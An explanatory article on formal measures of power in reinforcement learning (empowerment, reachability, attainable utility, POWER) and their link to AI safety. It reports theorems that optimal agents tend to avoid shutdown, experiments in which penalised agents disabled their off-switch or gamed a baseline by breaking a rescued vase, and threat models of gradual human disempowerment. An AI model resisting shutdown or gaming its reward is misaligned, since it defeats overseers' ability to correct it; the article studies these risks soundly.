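# Measuring human power in reinforcement learning: empowerment and the probability of attaining goals

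## What it means to measure an agent's power

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act step by step in an environment and learn from the results. The agent may be a program, a robot or, in a model, a person. Some agents can do far more in their environment than others, and since 2005 researchers have proposed several ways to express that difference as a number. Two of these measures matter most for people who share an environment with an AI system, called the assistant or, in several papers, the robot. *Empowerment* is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from a person's actions to future states, which is roughly how much difference those actions can make. *Goal-attainment capability* is the probability that the person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. A sum over many possible goals turns this capability into a score for the person's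 *individual power*. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved inequalities that connect empowerment and goal-attainment capability, and constructed environments in which a person has large empowerment but no chance of attaining any goal.

### Why AI safety wants a number

One reason to measure power is the worry that AI systems will gather it for themselves. Money and staying switched on help with nearly any project, so an AI system with almost any goal may have a reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown, an idea called instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalised this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They treated power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which fits the ordinary judgement that money is power and that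 a physically restrained person has little of it. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The proof concerns optimal behaviour in idealised environments, and they make no claim about when real systems might seek power on a large scale. Still, anyone trying to detect power-seeking in an AI system needs to be able to tell more power from less.

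The other worry is that people could lose control of their own societies without any AI system seizing it, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. On their account, economies and states serve human wants fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems run on human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and the share that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and content. One funded by oil has less reason, and one funded by the profits of AI systems might have very little. This loss of control could happen without anyone intending it, because each firm or ministry that replaces people with AI is only following its own incentives.

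People might grow richer while they lose influence, which makes the loss hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the relative case, economic growth, tax revenues and crime rates could all improve, so the usual statistics would not reveal the problem. They therefore call for measures of influence itself, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of how far citizens can still follow it. They concede that for many of these systems nobody has an external reference point.

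*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives a mechanism-based critique of gradual scenarios, and the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues is one of its two main targets. But whether human influence is eroding is partly an empirical question, and it is hard to answer without a way to measure how much influence people still have.

Measures of power from reinforcement learning are much narrower than any of these social indicators. They apply to one person, or a few, in an environment that somebody has described completely, down to the probability of every event. But they are exact, so two researchers who start from the same description of the environment (and, for some measures, the same list of goals and model of the person) must get the same number.

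### Ability and power over others

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two senses of "power". *Power-over* is the ability to get other people to do things they would not otherwise do, and *power-to* is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. A basketball coach has power over the players and decides how they train and where they play, but does so with their consent and for their good, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales calls illegitimate power-over *domination*, and domination by one party always disempowers another.

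One agent can gain power-to without another losing any. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich, and so able to do more, while the patients also become able to do more. Bales reads the claim that AI systems will tend to seek power as a claim about power-to, so the claim alone does not imply that people lose anything. They may well lose something, because an AI system could take land, energy or money from a limited stock, or use its abilities to change the world in ways that leave people fewer options. But that needs its own evidence, so a person's power has to be measured separately from the AI system's.

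Empowerment and goal-attainment capability both measure power-to, and neither measures domination itself. Suppose an assistant could lock every door in a house but never does. On the view Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the assistant still has power over the resident, because power-over is the ability to control someone, whether or not it is used. But both measures are calculated for the assistant's actual behaviour, so an ability it never uses does not change the resident's score.

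### States, actions and policies

The standard formal setting is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent chooses an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects what can happen next. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. On a high charge it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low charge it can also recharge. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the robot searches on a high charge, the charge stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α.

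A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state. For example, when the charge is low, a policy might assign probability 0.9 to recharging and 0.1 to waiting. When the agent follows a policy, the environment passes through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, called the *trajectory*, where the *horizon* T is the number of steps considered. The policy, the transitions, or both may be random, so one policy can produce many trajectories, each with its own probability.

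*Discounting* makes later events count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, an event t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same event now. At γ = 0.9, a goal the agent is certain to reach after exactly three steps counts as 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

Reinforcement learning usually expresses a goal as a *reward*, a number that the agent receives at each step and tries to accumulate. The office robot gets +1 for every can and −3 whenever it runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a goal more simply as a set of states, which the human attains when the environment enters any state in the set. "The battery is full" would be the set that contains only the state "high". The probability of attaining a goal always lies between 0 and 1 and means the same thing for every goal and every person. Reward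 has no such natural scale, since doubling every reward in a problem does not change which policy is best.

A person may want something that depends on the whole path rather than on any single state, such as never entering a certain room, or eating an apple only after finishing the coffee. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that such wishes can still be expressed as sets of states if each state includes a record of the history that led to it.

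When a person and an assistant act in the same environment, the decision process becomes a *Markov game*. In the version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, the human h and the assistant r choose their actions a_h and a_r simultaneously, and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a_h, a_r) depends on both. Both parties see the full state, a common simplification according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024); real agents often see only part of it. The human has one goal out of a finite set of N *candidate goals*, and the assistant cannot observe which. The assistant's policy therefore depends only on the state. The human's policy, called the *goal-conditioned human policy*, depends on both the state and the goal. It models how the person would act in each state if they were pursuing each goal, and it may include human error. In the work of both Heitzig and Potham and Ruiz-Serra and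 colleagues, the assistant knows the candidate goals but holds no belief about which one the person has.

From the human's side, the assistant is part of the environment. Suppose a door opens only if the human pushes it while the assistant releases the lock, which the assistant does with probability 0.8. The human's push then opens the door with probability 0.8. If the assistant switches to a policy of never releasing the lock, pushing does nothing. The human is as strong and clever as before but has less power. Any measure of human power in this setting therefore depends on the assistant's policy.

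### Information, in bits

Empowerment is defined using information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication. The basic quantity is *entropy*, the uncertainty about a variable X, measured in bits. It is given by H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the values X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess. When N possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N.

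*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as MI(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. For example, learning the colour of a card drawn at random from a full pack reduces the entropy of its suit from two bits to one, so the mutual information between colour and suit is one bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so H(Y) − H(Y | X) gives the same result.

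A *noisy channel* takes an input x and returns an output y with fixed probabilities P(y | x). MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives the example of a disk drive that transmits each binary digit correctly with probability 1 − f and flips it with probability f. If zeros and ones are equally common and f = 0.01, the mutual information between input and output is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits per digit. At f = 0.5, the output is random regardless of the input, so the mutual information is zero. At f = 1, every digit is wrong, but the mutual information is one bit per digit because flipping every output digit recovers the input.

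The input to a channel can be an agent's action instead of a message, with the next state as the output and the transition probabilities as the noise. Mutual information then measures *influence*, the extent to which the next state depends on the action.

Influence is different from the ability to attain goals. A guest in a cold hotel room might have sixteen buttons, each of which turns a decorative light a different colour. The guest can bring about any of sixteen outcomes, which amounts to log₂ 16 = 4 bits of influence, but will be cold whichever one they choose. The room next door has no buttons, and its heating always comes on. The guest there has no influence but is certain to attain the goal of a warm room. If the candidate goals also include a cool room to sleep in, that guest can attain only one of the two. A person who could reliably have whichever they wanted must have some influence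 over the temperature, and the inequalities of 2026 put a lower limit on how much.

### Two switches and two lamps

A room with two switches and two lamps is small enough for anyone to work out both measures by hand. The room starts dark. A person presses one switch, once, and exactly one lamp lights. Each switch usually lights its own lamp, but sometimes lights the other:

| Action | Lamp 1 lights | Lamp 2 lights |
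|---|---|---|
| Press switch 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Press switch 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

There are three states (dark, lamp 1 lit, lamp 2 lit) and two actions. The horizon is a single step, so a discount factor of 1 is sufficient. The person wants one particular lamp lit, so the candidate goals are the sets {lamp 1 lit} and {lamp 2 lit}, and N = 2. In the simplest goal-conditioned policy, the person presses the switch for the lamp they want. The assistant does not know which lamp that is. The table already includes the effect of the assistant's behaviour, which can be thought of as looking after the wiring. If it did this differently, the four probabilities would change.

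## Empowerment as the capacity of a channel from actions to states, from 2005

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use this example to explain why an agent without a task might still prefer some situations to others. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had turned the idea into a formula in 2005. They wanted a single quantity that would apply equally to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the sugar around a bacterium. They also wanted an agent to be able to calculate it from its immediate surroundings, without a reward or a task.

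Empowerment began as a drive for the agent itself. Researchers only later calculated it for a human and gave an assistant the goal of increasing it. Klyubin and his co-authors suspected that evolution had equipped organisms with such a drive, because natural selection gives feedback too rarely to shape a response to every situation. The survey presents this as a hypothesis without conclusive support. There is some evidence that empowerment matters to people. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

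### The definition

For an agent in state s₀ that looks T steps ahead, the definition of 2005 is

E(s₀) = max MI(A₁, …, A_T ; S_T | s₀),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of T actions. To calculate it, one lists every possible sequence and gives each a probability. The transition probabilities then determine how likely each final state S_T is after each sequence, and so how many bits the sequence and the final state share. Some distributions make this number large and others make it small. Empowerment is the largest value that any of them achieves, which information theorists call the *capacity* of the channel.

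The probabilities in the formula must be causal, meaning that they describe what would happen if the agent chose its action independently of everything else. A correlation in records of past behaviour may instead come from a third factor that affected both the action and the state.

In the original version, the output of the channel was the agent's later sensor reading rather than the state of the world, so an effect that the agent could not perceive did not increase its empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps this option by defining a "sensor" as a matrix that selects which components of the state count. The two definitions are equivalent when the agent observes the full state, as the human does in the Markov games of the previous section.

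### Counting outcomes when nothing is random

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one final state. Knowing the sequence therefore leaves no uncertainty about the final state, so the mutual information equals the final state's entropy. That entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach.

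A walker on a line who steps left or right twice has four possible sequences of steps but only three end points, because left-right and right-left both lead back to the start. The walker's empowerment is therefore log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Choosing among the four sequences with equal probability gives only 1.5 bits, because the walker then ends at the start half the time. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the best distribution for the general case, in which each sequence's probability is inversely proportional to the number of sequences that share its end point. Here left-left and right-right get ⅓ each, and the two sequences that return to the start get ⅙ each.

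The first demonstration used a maze of 10 × 10 cells, which Salge and colleagues reproduce. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and a move into a wall had no effect. Over five steps there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible action sequences. Empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells, from which the agent could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the most open, from which it could reach 46. Klyubin and colleagues also found that cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the other cells in the maze, although the calculation covers only five steps. Salge and colleagues warn that this link cannot hold in general, because an environment may change completely just beyond the horizon.

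A second experiment placed a box in the middle of an open grid and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensors included the box's position. When the agent could both push and perceive the box, empowerment was highest next to it, because different routes to the same cell left the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was the same everywhere, even though the agent's actions changed the world just as much. When the box could not be moved, empowerment was lower near it because it blocked the way, whether or not the agent could perceive it.

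Leaving a variable out of the state has the same effect as removing it from the sensors, as in the box experiment. Anyone who applies the measure to people therefore decides which of a person's effects count when they describe the environment. They also choose the horizon. With enough steps, an agent in the maze could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so empowerment would be log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits in every cell. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another. The measure then no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones.

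### The two lamps

When actions have noisy effects, counting the possible outcomes is not enough to measure empowerment. In the room with two switches and two lamps, the person can bring about either outcome, which would give one bit of empowerment if the switches were reliable. But each switch lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, so the person's empowerment is less than one bit.

Whichever switch the person presses, the remaining uncertainty about the lamp is the entropy of a 0.9 / 0.1 gamble:

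−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The mutual information is the lamp's entropy minus these 0.47 bits. Only the lamp's entropy depends on how the person chooses. It reaches its maximum of one bit when the two lamps are equally likely, which happens when the person presses each switch half the time. Empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits.

If a person pressed switch 1 nine times in ten, lamp 1 would light with probability 0.82, and the mutual information would fall to about 0.21 bits. If the person always pressed switch 1, the mutual information would be zero. An assistant that repaired the wiring completely would raise empowerment to one bit.

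### Finding the maximum: the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The symmetry of the two switches made the best distribution easy to guess. In general it has to come from a numerical search, and the standard method is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published separately in 1972. It treats each sequence of actions as if it were a single action a, and works as follows:

1. Start with any distribution p(a) that gives every action some probability. An action that starts at zero stays at zero.
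2. Calculate how probable each outcome s′ is overall under p.
3. For each action, calculate d(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) log₂ [P(s′ | a) / P(s′)], summed over outcomes. This number is large when the action's outcomes differ strongly from the average.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2^d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate Σ p(a) d(a) hardly changes.

Suppose the room gains a third, faulty switch that lights either lamp with probability ½. If each switch starts with probability ⅓, the two lamps are equally likely overall. Step 3 gives d ≈ 0.53 for the two working switches and d = 0 for the faulty one, so the first estimate of empowerment is 0.35 bits. After one update, the faulty switch's probability falls to 0.26 and the estimate rises to 0.39. After ten updates, the probability is about 0.01 and the estimate is about 0.52. The estimate continues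 to approach 0.53, so the faulty switch gives the person another action but does not increase their empowerment.

The number of possible action sequences makes the algorithm slow. According to Mohamed and Rezende, its computation grows with the number of actions to the power of the horizon, times the square of the number of states. Five actions over ten steps already make almost ten million sequences. Every movable object multiplies the number of states by the number of places it could be, and if the state is a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ states. The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes it as unsuitable for a robot that has to calculate while it moves.

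The capacity is easier to compute in special cases, such as when the final state is a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise, and the actions have a limited total variance. A procedure called water-filling then finds the capacity by splitting the variance among independent directions of influence, with more going to those with less noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses this method.

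### Learning an estimate from experience

Mohamed and Rezende avoided the enumeration by settling for a lower bound that a neural network can learn. They wrote the mutual information as H(A) − H(A | S_T), where A is the whole sequence. The first term is the entropy of a distribution that the algorithm itself controls. The second is the hard one, since it requires the true probability of each sequence given where the agent ended up. They replaced this probability with a network's guess, q(A | s₀, S_T), which gives

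MI(A; S_T | s₀) ≥ H(A | s₀) + average of log₂ q(A | s₀, S_T).

The inequality holds because no guess can give the true sequence a higher log-probability, on average, than the correct conditional distribution does, so a poor guess can only make the bound too low.

In the lamp example, an inaccurate guesser lowers the bound. The guesser sees which lamp is lit and has to guess which switch the person pressed, with both switches equally common. If the guesser assigns the correct probability of 0.9 to the matching switch, the bound equals the true value of 0.53 bits. If the guesser is overconfident and assigns 0.99, the bound is only 0.32 bits.

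Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the network learns from recent experience to infer action sequences from their start and end states. In the second, the distribution over sequences shifts towards those that the network can distinguish. Neither step uses the transition probabilities, and the amount of computation no longer grows exponentially with the horizon.

To check the method, Mohamed and Rezende built room layouts with at most 400 states, small enough for the exact algorithm, and trained their network on 20 × 20-pixel images of the same rooms with a horizon of five. The two maps of empowerment peaked in the same places, such as the centre of a large room or the area near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room layout, the correlation was 1.00 and R² was 0.90, so the network seems to have ranked positions almost perfectly but estimated their values less exactly.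 The ranking is enough for an agent that only has to choose where to go, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know how much power a person has.

Later experiments used environments too large for the exact algorithm. In one of them, lava slowly filled a maze, and the agent, which always took the action with the highest expected empowerment, walled itself off with bricks. This behaviour is sensible, but nobody could check the empowerment estimates behind it against exact values. The final estimates also come from another network fitted to the maximised bound, so they are not guaranteed to lie below the true value.

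### Agents that watch what happens

All the calculations so far are *open-loop*, meaning that the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions and does not observe the state again until the end. A driver who decided every turn of the wheel before setting off would crash, however much control the car allowed. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, used this comparison to argue that open-loop sequences are wrong even for measuring empowerment.

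They built a grid world to demonstrate the point. A narrow corridor leads into an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, on the other only up and down, and any other action sends the agent to a trap from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on. They calculated open-loop empowerment exactly for horizons of one to six steps. It was highest in the corridor, while in the square it was low and fell further as the horizon grew. An agent that observes its position, however, can cross the square safely and reach more of it with every extra step.

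Gregor and colleagues therefore replaced fixed sequences with *options*, policies with a rule for when to stop. They maximised the mutual information between the option and the final state. In training, the agent picks an option at random and follows it until it stops, and a network then infers from the final state which option it was. The reward is the log-probability that the network assigns to the correct option, minus the log-probability of the agent picking it. An option's reward is high when its final states are easy to distinguish from those of other options.

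In a 25 × 25 grid of four rooms, the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. Over 25 steps, the agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states with open-loop behaviour, compared with 45.9 when it responded to its position.

These figures are estimates from trained networks, and the training was fragile. The first version of the algorithm failed with neural networks unless the experimenters held the reward fixed while training the policy, and held the policy fixed while training the reward. It also discouraged exploration, because the inference network was inaccurate in unfamiliar places, which made the reward for going there low. The second version, which produced the figures, dropped the separate list of options and inferred each action from the final observation. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that this version's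 reward is biased in random environments, so training can settle on less than the maximum.

### Directed information

When an agent responds to what it sees, ordinary mutual information no longer measures influence. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each day's weather, and a person takes an umbrella exactly when it rained the day before. Over two days, the second day's choice reveals the first day's weather, so the actions and the weather share one bit of information even though the umbrella has no effect on the rain.

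In 1990 the information theorist James Massey proposed *directed information*, which counts only the flow from actions to later states:

MI(A → S | s₀) = Σ MI(A₁, …, A_t ; S_t | s₀, …, S_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Each term measures how much the actions up to step t reduce uncertainty about the state at step t, once the earlier states are known. In the umbrella example both terms are zero. When the agent fixes its actions in advance, directed information equals ordinary mutual information.

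Philippe Capdepuy applied directed information to empowerment around 2010 and showed in an example that feedback increases empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from this version because it is more general. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use it in their Markov game, where the human's empowerment is the maximum directed information over all policies in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. This is at most T log₂ |A_h|, where |A_h| is the number of actions the human can choose from at each step.

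This closed-loop value is never smaller than the open-loop value of 2005, because the maximum is over policies that include all fixed action sequences, and the trajectory includes the final state. It can be larger even without randomness. The walker on the line has three end points but four trajectories, since left-right and right-left pass through different places, so the value rises from 1.58 bits to 2. Published empowerment figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same form. In the two-lamp room, which lasts a single step, every form gives 0.53 bits.

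Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, defined another closed-loop form of empowerment, which they could calculate exactly with an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm updates a separate policy for each time step, and the computation required still grows exponentially with the horizon. Their main test was the "Windy Bridge", a grid in which a narrow bridge over deadly water leads to a large open area and wind randomly blows the agent off course. Open-loop empowerment dipped towards the middle of the bridge, so an agent that moved towards higher values would never cross. Process empowerment rose steadily across the bridge. The two measures were identical without wind, and the gap between them widened as the wind grew stronger.

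Process empowerment differs from Massey's directed information because it is the largest mutual information between the final state and everything before it, including the intermediate states as well as the actions. Suppose a coin lands and then stays as it fell, whatever the agent does. The first observation of the coin predicts the last one perfectly, so process empowerment over two steps is one bit, although the agent has no influence and directed information is zero. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the effect of such noise. They chose it because a version that counted only the actions did not readily yield an algorithm of the same kind. Part of the gap on the bridge may therefore reflect predictable drift rather than better control, and directed information is safer for measuring how much a person can affect.

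### A coin toss that nobody would follow

The behaviour that achieves the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment. In the two-lamp room, it consists of tossing a coin to decide which switch to press, which no one who wanted a particular lamp lit would do. Salge and colleagues stress that even an agent driven by empowerment never carries out the random action sequences used in the calculation. It calculates the empowerment of each neighbouring state and moves to the state with the highest value.

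A person's *effective empowerment* is the information their actions carry, given how they actually behave. Someone who always wants lamp 1 always presses switch 1. Their actions carry no information because they are fully predictable, so their effective empowerment is zero, while their empowerment remains 0.53 bits. Low effective empowerment can therefore mean either that a person is powerless or that they know what they want.

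Neither the open-loop nor the closed-loop definition of empowerment includes a goal. If someone rewired the room so that each switch usually lit the other lamp, empowerment would still be 0.53 bits. The absence of goals is a strength in a drive meant to work without a task, and it means the designer doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham consider it a defect in a measure of human power, because a number of bits has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals.

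Heitzig and Potham also object that empowerment ignores bounded rationality, the human tendency to choose imperfectly. Empowerment is a maximum over every possible way of acting, including ways the person would never discover. A resident who does not know which switch controls which lamp, and so lights the one they want only half the time, has the same empowerment as the electrician who installed the switches.

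## Power as an average over goals: reachability and attainable value, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers proposed three measures of how well an agent could do across many specific goals. The first two came from research on side effects. A robot that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but could never list everything else the robot might damage. Both measures instead let the designer penalise the robot for changing what it could still bring about.

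### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all policies. A journey that never arrives counts as zero. If γ = 1, reachability is the highest possible probability of ever getting to y. If γ is smaller, slow routes count for less.

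The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all states y,

where |S| is the number of states. This is the average loss of reachability, and gains in one place do not cancel losses in another. The agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty. A large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty, so a robot that has to make an omelette can break the eggs.

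One test used a small grid in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later. An older kind of penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Neither route allows that, because even after pushing the box back the agent ends up on the wrong side of it, so the penalty is the same for both and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more, because it makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, and agents trained with it took the longer route. But Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty and environment using a performance score that already included the side effect, which a designer who had not foreseen the side effect could not do.

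The choice of baseline, meaning what an agent's effects are compared with, matters as much as the formula. In a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, agents that compared the present with the starting state took a dish off the belt before a customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step removed both problems but creates a new one. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for one step means a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

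Krakovna and colleagues also considered a penalty for reducing the agent's empowerment. They objected that empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. If an agent swapped the sushi for a vase, it could still bring about as many different outcomes as before, but nobody could eat the sushi. Relative reachability captures this loss because it compares the states one by one.

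### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of reward functions. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_n in addition to the task reward R. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally for R_i. With ∅ as the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

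Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. A larger weight λ means the designer trusts the task reward less. In these experiments, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the penalty larger than the reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, and allows other scores in place of the Q-values.

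The penalty covers gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch increases what the agent can attain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues with the never-acted baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both gains and losses did not. They note that penalizing both can also hinder desirable changes.

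Turner and colleagues randomly generated the auxiliary reward functions for a grid much like the one with the box, so none was specifically about boxes in corners. Five were enough for the agent to reach the goal without trapping the box. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the best attainable values of different reward functions are correlated, since a stuck box makes many unrelated goals harder to achieve.

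The simplest version failed the off-switch test, though, because it compares outcomes only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Simulating several steps of inaction before comparing fixes this.

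### POWER

Both penalties measure changes in what an agent can attain. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues measured the level itself. Let V*_R(s, γ) be the total discounted reward that an optimal agent can expect from state s under reward function R. If 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions, then

POWER_𝒟(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average is over reward functions R drawn from 𝒟. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

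Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages ½, so its POWER is ½. An agent that can move at once to either of two states and stay there gets the better of two random numbers, which averages ⅔, so its POWER is ⅔. With three such states, POWER is ¾.

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits decision processes better than empowerment does. In one of their examples, empowerment never converges because it alternates between two values as the horizon grows. In another, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over the path it takes. They concede that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories might fix these problems. The directed-information version does count trajectories, so the second example is mainly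 a problem for the original definition.

### When optimal policies seek POWER

POWER depends heavily on the distribution 𝒟. If the only reward function in 𝒟 rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. To reach general conclusions, Turner and colleagues therefore considered every way of rearranging a reward function's values among the states.

Suppose an agent has to choose between a door that leads to shutdown and a second door that leads to two rooms, and it can stay in either room. Shutdown and the two rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, one of the rooms is worth the most, so the second door is optimal.

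Their theorem generalises this to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose actions a and b lead to long-run outcomes that share no states with each other or with the outcomes of any other action. Suppose also that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every outcome after b into one of the outcomes after a. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour a over b as favour b over a. The proof applies the same swap to the rewards, which pairs every reward function that strictly favours b with one that strictly favours a. Under the same conditions, a also tends to lead to more POWER. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it if the agent could stay in at least two other states instead.

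An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one example, one state gives access to three final states and has a POWER of ¾, while another gives access to only two of them and has a POWER of ⅔. But with random rewards, heading for the second state is optimal two times in three, because the first is a detour.

The theorems assume optimal behaviour and a finite environment that the agent observes fully. They also count all rearrangements of a reward function equally, although designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not yet explain when an agent that seeks POWER takes it from others, which is the question that matters for human power.

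### Thorstad's objection

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems lend little support to the fear of an AI catastrophe. He separates three claims, from weakest to strongest: that power would help with most goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, and results about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown fall well short of it. Even an agent whose only aim is to save the whales seeks POWER in the sense of the 2021 paper.

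Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds an objection to counting rearrangements. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could, in principle, have had the two values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it does not make this person any more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, the number of rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown is little evidence of which values training will produce.

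He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most rearrangements favour entering it, so designers could neutralise a dangerous agent by offering it Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, but that would mean counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

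The Dreamland example is also a problem for POWER. With random rewards, an agent that can move to any of 99 such states and stay there has a POWER of 0.99, compared with ½ for an agent in a single shutdown state, even though the first agent can do nothing that matters to anyone. How meaningful a POWER score is therefore depends on the list of states and the distribution of rewards used to calculate it.

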